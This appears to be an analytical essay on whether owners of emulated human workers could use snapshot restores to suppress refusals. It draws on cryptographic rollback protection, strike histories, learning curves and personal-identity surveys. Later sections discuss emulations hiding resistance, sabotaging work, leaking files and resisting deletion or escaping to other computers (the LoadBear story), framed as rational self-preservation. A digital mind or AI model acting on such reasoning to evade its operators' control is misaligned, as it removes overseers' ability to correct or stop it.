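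Hiding the gap altogether would be harder. If the owner sets Ruth's clock back by three days, every email, deadline and news report from then on has to reach her three days late. After ten such restores she is a month behind, but a contract lawyer needs to date contracts correctly. The owner can keep her finished drafts and conceal them from her, but then she cannot build on them. Her colleagues have to be restored with her, follow a script, or work somewhere else. The client needs a different lawyer, because the client cannot be restored to an earlier date. The owner would then have given up most of what made Ruth worth keeping. Isolation would be easy only for a worker whose tasks are short and unconnected, and who never needs to know the date.

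The easiest course is probably to admit the gap and lie about the cause. Ruth could not use her own memory to disprove a story about a failed disk. But Ben would have to believe it too, and it would sound less likely each time it was used.

### A single timeline

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2021) asked how to protect an emulated person from whoever runs the computer. He would first give the person a virtual home where she controls what she sees and hears and can pause herself at any time. He would then seal the person and the home together using indistinguishability obfuscation, a form of cryptography that scrambles a program so that others can run it but cannot usefully inspect it. The sealed program accepts an encrypted state and an input, checks that the state is genuine, runs the person forward one step, and encrypts and signs the result,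 so the owner could no longer read or edit Ruth's mind.

The owner could still restore her, because an old encrypted state is just as genuine as a new one. Christiano considers this a serious danger. An attacker could save someone, try a billion different inputs on her, and keep the one that got the response they wanted. Even a very careful person might let her guard down once, which is all the attacker needs to make progress and build on it. The owner would be doing the same thing on a much smaller scale by retrying repeatedly. She might also have told the attacker something in a run that she no longer remembers. Christiano writes that on ordinary computers "there is no possible way" for the sealed program to prevent this by itself.

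He therefore proposes a right to a single timeline, which would guarantee that nobody can run an emulation forward more than once from the same point or return her to an earlier state without her permission. The simplest version needs a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter. For each input to the emulation, the device signs the input together with the counter's current number, then adds one to the counter. The sealed program runs only if the signature is valid and the number is next in sequence.

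Suppose the counter stands at 1,000 when the manager emails Ruth to ask her to work late. The device signs the email with the number 1,000 and moves on to 1,001. Ruth reads the email and refuses. The owner then loads the state from just before the email and tries a friendlier email. That state accepts only an input numbered 1,000, and the device will never sign a new input with that number, so Ruth does not run.

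The owner could give her the original email again, since its signature is still valid. If her random numbers also come from inside the sealed program, she would refuse in exactly the same words. So the scheme appears to allow exact replay. This would not help an owner who wanted a different answer, but a cruel owner could use it to put her through the same bad day again.

Christiano also describes a version with simpler hardware, a device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. Each input uses up 100 devices. A cryptographic function turns the input and the serial numbers of the next 100 devices into a string of 100 ones and zeros. Each digit determines which secret the operator must extract from one device. A different input would produce a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its second secret, which it cannot do. If Ruth received 200 inputs,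 she would use up 20,000 devices a day. A third version replaces the trusted devices with a small quantum computer holding a secret that nobody can copy. Christiano gives it at least 85% odds of working, but says it needs further analysis.

### What a single timeline would cost, and what it would not prevent

Exact replay can let an owner use a backup without undoing the worker's past. If a disk fails on Thursday, the owner can load Monday's snapshot and feed in every signed input since then, which brings Ruth to the moment of the failure with nothing lost. Elnozahy and colleagues describe ordinary programs recovering from logs in much the same way. But if a fire destroys the signing device, nothing can sign Ruth's next input, and all her backups are useless. A spare device could take over if she had approved it beforehand, but an owner with a working spare could also use it to run a second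 Ruth.

Replay also doesn't help if a software fault has damaged her mind, because it reproduces the damage. She would need to return to an earlier state and then do something different, which the guarantee rules out. An exception for accidents would be hard to write because, as Chu and colleagues point out, a restarted program cannot distinguish an accident from an attack. An owner who wanted to use the exception could deliberately crash the machine.

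The slowdown is far more discouraging. Christiano estimates that sealing a program this way makes it run around ten billion times slower, so one second of Ruth's life would take about 317 years. He suggests sealing only a small controller, which would check a much larger computation done by faster methods. He would not be surprised if this reduced the slowdown to a factor of two, but he also finds ten or ten thousand quite plausible. Even a factor of two would double the cost of running Ruth, and on Hanson's account, wages would be close to running costs. Christiano himself expects that most digital people will never have this protection.

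The scheme also leaves the owner in control of whether the sealed program runs. The owner can still delete Ruth when she refuses, or pause her and never start her again, but can no longer bring back a willing Ruth who knows nothing about the refusal. That would put the owner in roughly the same position as an employer today, who can dismiss a worker but can't make her forget why.

The guarantee would not cover copies made before the sealing either. Christiano hopes that a person could destroy any unprotected copies of herself, but the owner might keep one. Ruth would also have to trust the maker of the signing device, which would presumably sit in the owner's building.

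### Rollback protection in today's computers

Companies already pay for protection against this kind of tampering with ordinary software. A customer who rents a computer from a cloud provider can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the provider cannot read or change. The disk is outside this area. Encryption stops the provider from reading the disk or forging its contents, but the provider can still restore an older, genuine copy.

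Chu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the number of attempts on disk. An attacker can make some guesses, crash the machine, restore the disk to its state before the count went up, and repeat this without limit. Ruth's patience is a little like that count, since a restore resets it before each new attempt to persuade her.

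Some defences only detect the rollback. If its data are out of date, the program refuses to run on them, but its work may be lost for good. Chu and colleagues observe that this turns the attack into a denial of service, in which the attacker can stop the program but cannot make it act on false information. Christiano's counter limits Ruth's owner in much the same way.

*ROLLBACCINE*, their own system, also recovers the missing data. It sits between a program and its disk and copies everything the program writes to other machines. If someone restores the disk to an old state, the system fetches the newer data from a copy and the program carries on. To save time, it waits for copying to finish only when the program has marked the data as something it must not lose, and copies the rest in the background. In most of the tests, which included a database and a file storage system, this slowed the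 programs by at most 19%. In a test that imitated a mail server, which saves very often, throughput fell by 71% and delays grew 2.7 times.

A slowdown of 19% is much easier to accept than a factor of ten billion, but the two systems do different jobs. Chu and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound and that nobody attacks it physically, and their system protects only what a program writes to disk. Ruth's whole mind changes from moment to moment, and copying up to three petabytes to another machine after each change would be a much heavier load than running a database. The method also needs at least one other machine that still has the latest data. If the owner ran all the machines and could switch them off or wipe them together, there might be no newer version of Ruth left to recover.

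A cloud customer pays for protection against the company that runs the machine. Ruth's owner both pays the bills and runs the machine, so he has no reason to spend money on giving up the power to restore her. She would probably have a single timeline only if a law required it or if she had insisted on it in a contract before anyone made the first copy of her.

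## What workplaces show about replaced staff and lost experience

The closest an ordinary employer can come to restoring a worker to an earlier state is to dismiss everyone who resists and hire people who haven't, as the US government did with its air traffic controllers in 1981.

### The controllers who replaced the strikers

The controllers' union, PATCO, opened talks that February with 97 demands. According to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, sixty of them concerned working conditions, including staffing levels, lighting and the dress code. The union also wanted a 32-hour week instead of 40, full retirement benefits after twenty years, and a raise of $10,000 a year for everyone, on salaries that ranged from $20,462 to $49,229. Meeting all the demands would have cost an estimated $770 million.

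On 3 August more than 13,000 of the roughly 16,000 controllers went on strike, according to the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026). President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, fired the more than 11,000 who didn't, and banned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from rehiring them.

In 1987 the controllers unionised again, voting to form the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. FedSmith's *Labor Relations at the FAA* (2014) outlines the union's history. Organising is milder than striking, but it is still resistance. The new union bargained over pay and time off, as the old one had. In 2003 a government inspector found hundreds of agreements, most negotiated at single facilities, that had led to $30 million in salary incentives and 65,000 hours of time off.

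The job had hardly become easier in the meantime. *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues*, 1987 testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes fewer controllers handling much more traffic than before the strike. Even with extra overtime, some facilities could not cover their shifts or find enough qualified instructors. The strikers had asked for shorter hours and adequate staffing, and their successors were working overtime in understaffed facilities. Unions usually form around complaints like these, though that doesn't establish why anyone voted for this one.

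When GAO surveyed controllers in 1986, 69% of those hired since the strike opposed rehiring the strikers, compared with 57% of those who had been working for the FAA at the time. Opposition was weakest, at 45%, among controllers who thought there were too few staff. A year after the survey, this same workforce had its own union. People who did not want the earlier protesters back could still organise over their own conditions.

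Dismissing the controllers changed the people but left much of the job as it was. Restoring Ruth changes neither, since she has the same hours and the same character that led her to refuse on Thursday. If resistance can return after an employer replaces most of the workforce, it should be at least as likely to return in one worker who has already resisted once. The replacements had also taken strikers' jobs, which suggests they were less inclined to unionise than average, and they knew that the strikers had been dismissed.

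But there are other explanations. Nearly 5,000 controllers kept their jobs in 1981, and some of them may have led the organising. Everyone knew about the strike, so the newcomers could learn which demands had support and which tactics had failed. A restored Ruth would know nothing of her own refusal unless somebody told her. This is also only one workforce, and it took six years to form a union. Other employers may have replaced their strikers and never faced a union again, and they would not appear in a history of the controllers.

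### Ten years of rebuilding

In June 1986 GAO thought the FAA had little chance of reaching its staffing goals of 14,480 controllers that year and 15,000 the next. The agency had reached 15,000 by the 1987 testimony. But the official workforce included trainees at the FAA's academy and people doing clerical work, according to GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986). Qualified controllers took much longer to replace. In September 1990 the FAA had 10,800 of them, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the agency about 700 people short of its overall goal of 18,300, with some of the country's busiest facilities well below their staffing standard.

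Part of the reason was that 45% of trainees were failing. If that rate had applied throughout, replacing 11,000 qualified controllers would have taken

11,000 ÷ 0.55 = 20,000

trainees. The FAA also tried paying experienced controllers extra to move to the busiest facilities or stay there, with limited success after almost two years.

Ruth's owner would not face anything like this after one restore, because Ruth would still be a qualified lawyer. An owner of emulated controllers could also train one person, save her, and start enough copies to fill every vacancy. The FAA's experience is closer to what an owner would face after rejecting every available snapshot of a worker as too inclined to resist and starting again with somebody else.

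### Tyres made during a dispute

Unlike the fired controllers, the strikers at the Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, came back and worked beside their replacements for months.

Early in 1994 Firestone demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between days and nights, and a 30% pay cut for new hires. The union's contract ran out in April, and its members went on strike in July. The company hired replacements almost at once. In May 1995 the union offered to return without a contract, but the company kept the replacements and recalled the strikers gradually. The two sides did not agree on a new contract until December 1996.

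Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, a study they published in a journal two years later, asked whether the dispute had made the tyres worse. Their main evidence was a company list of claims for damage or injury involving 2,597 tyres of one size, made between 1991 and 1999. They compared claims about Decatur's dispute-era tyres with claims about tyres it made in other years. They then subtracted the change over the same years at two other plants, in North Carolina and Quebec, so that anything affecting the whole company would cancel out. They adjusted for how many tyres each plant made and how old the tyres were. On the logarithmic scale they used, the remaining difference was 1.48, and

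e^1.48 ≈ 4.39

so a tyre made at Decatur during the dispute was about 4.4 times as likely to lead to a claim as it would otherwise have been, an increase of 339%. Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects killed about 46 people.

Firestone's own stress tests support the same conclusion. The company ran tyres on a machine at rising speeds until they burst, holding load, pressure and temperature steady. Decatur's dispute-era tyres failed about 17 miles sooner than the comparison predicted, but all of them passed the industry standard that the test was for. Hanson worried that an unhappy worker in a complex job can do damage nobody traces to her, and here a standard test missed a difference that later showed up in accidents.

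The timing of the complaints doesn't fit the obvious explanation, that the replacements lacked experience. William Newton, a retired Decatur tyre builder, said it takes two years to become good at the job, and most of the replacements had been there only months. But when Krueger and Mas sorted complaints by the month in which each tyre was made, they found one peak in the first half of 1994, before any replacement had arrived. Complaints were relatively few for tyres made early in the strike, including early 1995, when the plant depended heavily on replacements. The highest peak came from late 1995 into 1996, when returning strikers and replacements were working together.

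This evidence could give an owner some comfort, because workers who remembered the dispute, or had to work beside people on the other side of it, may have done more harm than workers who lacked practice. Like a Decatur replacement, the restored Ruth has less experience of the job but no memory of a fight. But the first peak came when the company was demanding concessions, before anyone had gone on strike. A restored worker who hears the same demands has the same reason to care less about her work. Her colleagues would also remember the dispute, as workers did during the second peak, unless the owner restored them too.

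The monthly figures are less certain than the overall effect. The plant manager testified that the factory scrapped more material than expected during the dispute, so inspectors may have caught many of the replacements' mistakes before the tyres reached a car. Krueger and Mas suggest that inspections may have become less strict in the second half of 1995. The long rotating shifts could also have tired everyone. The researchers warn against generalising, since they could study the plant only because its tyres had failed badly enough to cause a recall and an investigation.

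### Machines that sold for less

Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, is a test case that does not start from a known disaster. Its dispute with the United Auto Workers lasted from 1991 to 1998 and included two strikes, replacement workers, and a work-to-rule campaign in which union members followed orders exactly and took no initiative. For long stretches, the regular workforce worked without a contract.

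Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, reasoned that second-hand buyers of the machines would notice careless work even if the company could not see it. He collected records of more than 48,000 auction sales of used Caterpillar equipment. The serial numbers did not identify the factory, so he compared machines made in the United States, mostly in unionised plants, with machines made abroad. His main comparison matched machines by model, year of manufacture and year of sale. American machines made in 1990 sold for almost 4% more than their foreign equivalents, while those made in 1991 sold for 2% less. Over the whole dispute, American machines lost about 5% of their value relative to foreign ones, and most of the loss disappeared once the dispute ended.

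Appraisers at the auctions also rated the dispute-era machines lower, in reports that bidders did not see. Those machines were resold about 30% more often. A comparison that matched machines less closely showed no discount. Mas attributes the difference to production cuts, which made American machines scarcer and raised their prices. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the result depends on how the machines are matched.

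The average machine sold for about $80,000, so a 5% discount is $4,000 per machine, or $400 million across the roughly 100,000 machines affected. Caterpillar may still have saved more than it lost. Mas estimates that it saved around $500 million in wages over the dispute, compared with the contract its rival Deere had signed, and as much as $1.4 billion if the lower wages lasted. He could not measure every other cost, such as customers who switched brands for good. But an owner who learned that restores made Ruth's work 5% worse might make a similar calculation and decide to keep restoring her without changing her hours.

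The date of the first discount complicates a strategy based on snapshots. Caterpillar's first strike began in November 1991, so workers who had not yet stopped work made most of that year's machines. Mas notes that union officials were warning members of a possible strike as early as October 1990. Quality at Decatur also fell months before the walkout. If Ruth's work gets worse before she refuses anything, a snapshot from just before the refusal would preserve the attitude behind the bad work, which is the problem of late detection again.

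An earlier snapshot might also preserve the expectations that led a worker to resist. Randy Morrell, a Caterpillar worker, complained that throughout the 1980s the company had told its workers to share ideas and benefits, and that in 1991 this was "jerked out from under us". Restoring him to 1990 would have erased his anger but left him expecting the sharing to continue, and he might well have become just as angry when it ended. A restore would do more to reduce resentment over a passing event, such as the April 1992 letter in which Caterpillar threatened to replace its strikers permanently.

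### The hundredth contract

In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell steadily as a factory built more of them. His work led to a rule of thumb known as the 20% learning curve, which Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explains. Each time total output doubles, the work needed for one more unit falls by 20%. In symbols,

*time for unit n* = *time for the first unit* × *n*^(−0.322)

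where the exponent is −0.322 because 2^(−0.322) = 0.8.

Suppose Ruth's drafting follows this curve, and that she has just finished her hundredth contract for a client when the owner restores her to the point at which she had finished ten. She has lost a factor of ten in experience, so each contract takes her about 10^0.322 ≈ 2.1 times as long as before. The penalty for going back to other points is smaller:

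| Restored from contract 100 to contract | Time per contract, compared with contract 100 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1.03 times |
| 50 | 1.25 times |
| 25 | 1.56 times |
| 10 | 2.10 times |

How much a restore slows Ruth depends on the share of her contracts it erases, not on the number alone. Losing ten contracts out of a hundred slows her by about 3%, but losing ten out of twenty slows her by 25%. A restore would therefore do least harm to a veteran with a recent snapshot and most to somebody still learning the job.

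She also speeds up again as she relearns. If the owner restores her from the hundredth contract to the tenth, her next 90 contracts take about 44% longer than if she had carried on. Restoring her repeatedly to the same snapshot slows her more, because she would otherwise have kept improving. Five stretches of 90 contracts, each starting from the tenth, take about 51% longer than the same 450 contracts without any restores.

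These figures probably overstate the loss for one lawyer, because Wright was measuring whole factories. A factory gets faster partly because its engineers improve the tools and the order of the work, and those improvements would remain if somebody restored a riveter. Benkard thinks they matter most in industries such as chemicals, which depend on equipment, while in aircraft and shipbuilding the gains come mainly from workers repeating their tasks. Drafting contracts seems closer to the second kind. Still, Ruth's earlier drafts would remain on the server as templates, along with any handover notes.

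The rate also varies from one product to another. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and the 112th took about one-sixth as many hours as the first. Hours fell by about 23% with each doubling of the number built, slightly faster than the rule of thumb. An owner would want to measure Ruth's own curve, and snapshots would make that easy. The owner could start one copy from the tenth contract and another from the hundredth, give both the same new contract, and time them.

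### Do organisations forget?

After the 112th L-1011, the hours Lockheed needed to build each plane rose. Under the ordinary learning curve, they should not have risen, because Lockheed gained experience with every plane it finished. Benkard attributes the rise to organisational forgetting, in which a company loses experience over time, largely because experienced people leave or change jobs.

Lockheed's production of the L-1011 swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. The company laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back when orders recovered. A union seniority agreement made this worse by letting senior workers move into other jobs whenever a post opened or closed. A single opening could lead to moves across as many as ten positions, and each person who moved had to learn new work.

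Benkard considers other causes of the extra hours. Lockheed had a strike at the end of 1977, but hours per plane reached their second peak three years later. If the company had simply kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have been highest when production was lowest, but they peaked when output did. A more serious complication is that Lockheed began building a shorter version of the plane in 1978, with a different fuselage and fewer doors. Benkard argues that experience with the older models only partly carried over, so some of the extra hours may have come from learning to build the new one. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?*, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, asked whether workers on a slowing assembly line forget their jobs or something else disrupts them.

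Economists have had a similar disagreement over American shipyards in the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly, and that the total number of ships a yard had built greatly overstated the knowledge it retained. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and he thought the true rate might well be zero.

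The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes monthly losses of experience of 15% to 25% for the earlier study and 3% to 6% for Thompson's. A yard that stopped building ships would lose half its experience in about two and a half to four months at the higher rates, and in one to two years at the lower ones. If Thompson's estimate of zero is right, it would lose none. On a 20% learning curve, losing half its experience would make the yard's next ship take 25% more work.

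Thompson's correction does not reduce the learning lost in a restore, because a restore erases recent learning whether or not it would have faded. But an emulated worker would have a large advantage over a shipyard, because skill saved in a snapshot does not fade. The owner could save Ruth after her hundredth contract, switch her off when business was slow, and start her again two years later with her skill intact. The same ability would have helped Lockheed a great deal. Ruth might still have to catch up on changes in the law and the client.

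### What the employer learns from a complaint

When a worker refuses a task, the owner loses some work but learns something about the job. Krueger and Mas mention testimony that Decatur workers had orders to remove blisters from tyre sidewalls by piercing them with an awl, a small pointed tool. "I protested it, but I done it," said one of them, Jan Wagoner. If the company could have restored Wagoner to a point before the protest, it would have had a worker with no complaint, but the tyres would still have had holes in them.

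The Caterpillar case gives some evidence against the view, which a manager might hold, that complaints made during a dispute are mostly a way of applying pressure. Complaints to the US workplace safety regulator from Caterpillar's plants rose by 225% in 1992 and by another 92% in 1993, about a sixfold increase in total. Complaints from Deere's plants did not noticeably rise. If the extra complaints had been frivolous, inspectors should have found violations in a smaller share of them. Mas found no apparent fall in that share, so the number of confirmed problems seems to have risen about as fast as the number of complaints.

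However, workers at Caterpillar's unionised plants made only 142 such complaints between 1984 and 2001, about eight a year, so a moderate fall in their quality would be easy to miss. A rise in real violations also doesn't show that plants became more dangerous, because workers may have begun reporting hazards they used to put up with. Those reports would still give an employer useful information about hazards that already existed.

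Listening to workers can also affect whether they stay. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham ran an experiment in Indian garment factories just after a pay rise that had disappointed the workers. They asked randomly chosen workers, in an anonymous survey, what they thought of their jobs, conditions and supervisors. Those workers were less likely to quit or miss work afterwards, and the effect was strongest among the most disappointed. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of person who speaks up.

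The experiment measured how being asked for their opinions affected the workers, not how much their employers learned from the answers. Still, asking Ruth for her opinion might make her less likely to refuse, even if her hours didn't change. But each restore would erase her satisfaction at having had her say, so the owner would have to ask again every time, and would probably tire of the questions long before she did.

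Restoring Ruth doesn't have to erase what the owner knows. The owner could write down when she refused, what she said and what had happened that week, and could keep a copy of her state from Thursday. Months later, the owner could start that copy and ask her to explain. An owner who restored her ten times and varied the hours, the client and the manager would learn more about why she refuses than an ordinary employer could from one resignation letter.

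Some information would still be lost. When the same client tries to slip something into a contract for the third month, the restored Ruth will think it is the first time. A record would also leave out anything she had noticed but not yet mentioned. And if her owner restores her every two days so that she never gets to the point of objecting, there will be no refusals to record.

Records may also go unread. Firestone had the claims data that Krueger and Mas later analysed, but according to testimony in Congress, it did not monitor them closely for safety until July 2000, a month before the recall. Ruth's file would depend on whoever ordered her restores. If she had refused because of her manager, he would probably be the one recording why, and after the restore she could not correct him.

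## Whether workers would fear a restore, and whether fear would secure compliance

An owner who keeps having to restore Ruth, the emulated lawyer who objects to her hours, might hope that the threat of a restore would deter her from refusing. That depends on what she knows about restores and what she thinks one would do to her.

### A penalty the offender cannot remember

Punishment may discourage the offender from offending again, and may also discourage other people who hear about it. A restore is an odd way to discourage the offender. If the owner fined Ruth for refusing on Thursday, she would remember the fine the next time her hours annoyed her. If the owner restores her to Monday morning, she remembers neither the refusal nor the penalty, so she is only as afraid of refusing as she was on Monday.

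Ruth might have been afraid on Monday if she had already known the policy. The owner could announce, before taking any snapshots, that anyone who refuses will be restored to an earlier one. Ruth would then remember the warning after every restore, but she would only ever know it as a threat, however many times the owner had carried it out.

The owner could also tell Ruth afterwards that she refused last Thursday and has been restored. But she would then know that a version of herself with three more days' experience of the job thought the hours were bad enough to refuse. People tend to trust their own judgement, so the warning might bring the objection back sooner. She would also notice that she feels fine. Any restored worker can honestly say that the restore didn't hurt, since the version that might have said otherwise is no longer running.

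Ruth's colleagues do remember. But on Friday Ben and Clara see her cheerfully drafting contracts, which is unlikely to deter them unless they know she was restored and find that disturbing. To frighten them, the owner has to publicise the restore, and then can't tell Ruth that a disk failed. If the owner also restores Ben and Clara to Monday, because Ruth had recruited them, they forget both the plot and what happened to her.

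Copies of Ruth in other offices might be a better audience. Hanson asks which copies society should punish when one commits a crime, and suggests that holding them all responsible would be workable, though perhaps not ideal. If the penalty were a fine, the copies could insure themselves against each other's behaviour. Fining every running copy would avoid the memory problem, but it would also give them all a grievance about something they hadn't done.

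Some groups might not respond to threats against individuals. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a tentative list of proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that legal penalties are based on the assumption that people fear being punished personally. Minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fit that assumption, so penalties might have to target the goal itself or whoever created the minds.

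### Forgetting or dying

On one view, Ruth would have only forgetting to fear. She would lose three days and carry on, like someone who was too drunk to remember a party, to use Hanson's comparison. On the other view, the Ruth who refused would die on Thursday, and the earlier version that took her place would be a different person with the same name and childhood.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, Derek Parfit's teletransporter, which *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) discusses. The machine scans a traveller's body while taking it apart, sends the information to Mars, and builds a replica there out of new matter. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think it kills the traveller.

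Philosophers answered this question in two surveys. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports a 2009 survey of the regular faculty of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. Of the 1,972 people invited, 931 took part. A larger survey in 2020 included the same question and added one about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the person's brain. Its figures are in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

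| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% | 931 |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.24% | 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.46% | 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |

The percentages combine people who accept an answer with those who lean towards it. The 2020 rows add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. The table isn't good evidence of a large swing towards death, because the 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers and left out those who skipped the question. Among comparable departments, the share choosing survival hardly changed, from 36.2% to 36.0%, and the share choosing death rose from 31.1% to 34.3%.

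Neither question quite describes a restore, because the person who steps out of the teletransporter remembers pressing the button, while the restored Ruth remembers nothing of Thursday. Shulman similarly points out that the 2009 question covers only a person's later "descendants", not "copy-siblings", who share an ancestor. Thursday's Ruth and the restored Ruth are siblings because both continue from Monday's snapshot. A philosopher could consistently hold that travellers survive because they keep their memories, and that Thursday's Ruth dies because some of hers are lost. Another might think that Ruth would survive going back three days but not thirty years.

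The uploading question is about moving from a brain to a computer, which Ruth has already done. Some of the 54% who chose death may doubt that a computer could have a mind, or think that a person is a particular living body. Those are reasons to worry about becoming an emulation, but they have little bearing on what a restore does to someone who already is one. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma.

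The philosophers in these surveys are also unlikely to resemble emulated workers. People who expect uploading to kill them will be less willing to volunteer for it. Hanson expects selection to continue after uploading. He imagines people being offered the chance to make a copy that might earn a great deal but will probably run out of money and lose its computer. People who regard that ending as no worse than forgetting a party will accept more often than people who regard it as death, so they will leave more copies. If he is right, the workers most willing to be copied will also be the hardest to frighten with a restore.

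### If she expects only to forget

A worker who expects to forget has something to lose. Ruth would lose a friendship, some skill, and a decision she had thought about carefully. But it may not be enough to stop her. Suppose she thinks that refusing has a 10% chance of winning her better hours for good, and that otherwise the owner will restore her. If she values three days of memories as much as three days' holiday, refusing is worth it whenever

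0.1 × *value of better hours* > 0.9 × 3 days

which means whenever the better hours are worth more to her than 27 days' holiday. Over a career, they would be worth far more than that.

Failure wouldn't discourage her either. An ordinary worker who has asked for better hours and failed nine times may well give up, but a restored Ruth always thinks she is asking for the first time. If her chance of success stayed at 10% per run, she would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. But the owner remembers the earlier attempts and might get better at refusing her.

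The owner could make the penalty heavier by restoring an earlier snapshot. Losing a year would frighten most people much more than losing three days, so the owner could set workers back a day for a refusal and a year for organising a strike. But the owner would then also lose a year of the worker's training.

### If she expects to die

A worker who thinks a restore would kill her has a strong reason to comply, and many such workers probably would. But a worker could also avoid a restore by hiding her resistance. Ruth, for example, could keep her opinion to herself and draft slightly worse contracts.

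The threat might also make Ruth resist more seriously. In 1970 the economist George Stigler wrote about marginal deterrence, the effect of a penalty on how serious an offence someone commits. If a thief faces the same punishment however much he steals, the punishment gives him no reason to steal less. If Ruth expects to die for declining to draft a contract, she risks nothing more by recruiting the whole office or sending the client's files to a newspaper.

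She might even prefer the more serious offence, since someone who expects to have only until Thursday evening might well choose to do something that will outlast her. The restore will erase her refusal, but it won't undo a letter she has sent to a newspaper.

Using an older snapshot would not help the owner here, because a worker who expects to die on Thursday may not care whether her replacement dates from Monday or last year. The owner would need lighter penalties for lighter offences, such as docking her pay, and would have to save restores for the worst offences, giving up the convenience of restoring her whenever she refuses. Threatening her with pain as well would raise the maximum penalty, but the same problem would arise at the new maximum.

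In one respect, dying in a restore would also be easier to accept than an ordinary death. Shulman thinks his self-sacrificing soldier might die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. The owner provides such a copy by restoring Ruth. Her friends and family would still have a Ruth, and knowing that might make it easier for her to risk her life for her colleagues' hours.

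### Resolving in advance to refuse

Perhaps Ruth could make restores pointless. She could resolve to refuse after every one, so that the owner gained nothing by restoring her.

Say the owner wants 12-hour shifts and Ruth thinks eight hours is fair. She works three 12-hour shifts before refusing, so each run from Monday's snapshot gives the owner 36 hours of work, compared with 24 if the owner had accepted her terms. Restoring her benefits the owner as long as the lost learning and the restart together set the owner back by less than the extra 12 hours of work. If she refused on the first morning, each run would give the owner nothing, and the owner would do better to offer her eight-hour shifts.

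This works only if she knows on the first morning that there is something to refuse. In the original week she took three days to find out how long the owner was running her, and resolving to refuse unfair hours would not help her find out sooner. She would do better to resolve not to start work until somebody outside the firm had confirmed the date and told her how many times the owner had restored her.

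The timing of the resolution matters even more, because each restore to Monday's snapshot erases a resolution she made on Wednesday night but preserves one she made on Sunday.

The owner can respond by choosing an earlier snapshot. If Ruth made her resolution on Sunday, the owner can remove it by restoring Saturday's snapshot, losing only a little more training. If she made it five years ago, the owner loses five years of training. If she made it before her brain scan, every snapshot contains it, and the owner has to find another lawyer, who may have made the same resolution.

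This suggests that workers should make their resolutions before the scan. But a resolution deters the owner only if the owner believes it, and an owner who hears about it beforehand can copy somebody else. If Ruth keeps hers secret, the owner may restore her several times before concluding that restoring her isn't worthwhile. A lawyer with rare skills could announce her terms and still be copied, but an ordinary one would probably be passed over unless most of her competitors did the same.

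The resolution also has to be very firm, because the owner can keep trying. If Ruth sticks to it 95% of the time, 50 independent attempts give the owner a 92% chance of success, as in the earlier example of retrying. To keep that chance below 10%, she would have to stick to it about 99.8% of the time. That is easier for a worker who expects only to forget, since she would lose about an hour of memories by refusing on the first morning. A worker who thinks she will die each time would need far more resolve. The strategy would therefore be easiest for the workers who fear a restore least, and they have the least need of it.

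### LoadBear's terms

In the story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, an emulation named LoadBear has written out terms of this kind. He was a man whose body was frozen in 2028 and whose brain was scanned in 2037. By 2040 he lets anyone download and run the state from that scan if they accept his conditions, which he calls the Instrument. They may not torture him or burden him with unreasonable debts, and they must let him contact at least one of several outside bodies without censorship.

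One clause requires "that LoadBear's prior consent" before any running copy is restored. LoadBear reasons that taking a copy all the way back to the original scan makes it as if that copy had never run, so he treats any restore as much the same as deleting the running copy. Consent counts only if he is competent to give it, so an owner can't get him drunk and hold him to what he agreed. An owner who no longer wants him should pause him and store his current state, or give it to someone who will store it.

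If these terms applied to Ruth, the owner would need the agreement of Thursday's Ruth, since she is the one the restore would delete. Monday's willingness to work would not be enough. But if Ruth had agreed to restores on Monday and changed her mind by Thursday, the owner might argue that Monday's agreement was the prior consent the clause requires.

In the story, LoadBear publicly promised before he died to respect other people's rights and to defend anyone who made the same promise, including himself. Every copy remembers this promise, but the running copies agreed on the Instrument only after the scan, so a fresh copy doesn't know about it. LoadBear asks owners to start each copy with a script that explains it. If an owner skipped the script, the copy would still be generally disposed to defend himself but would not know his own terms.

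This is why the right to outside contact matters. A copy who can reach the others can learn about the Instrument from them, and they can notice when he goes missing. In the story, 2,387 copies are running, and another 182 have failed to check in and are presumed or known to be paused or deleted. If an owner cuts off contact, LoadBear considers himself free and will probably look for another computer. If he expects somebody to delete him without his agreement, he will almost certainly resist for as long as he is running. An owner should worry about the same resistance from any worker who regards a restore as death.

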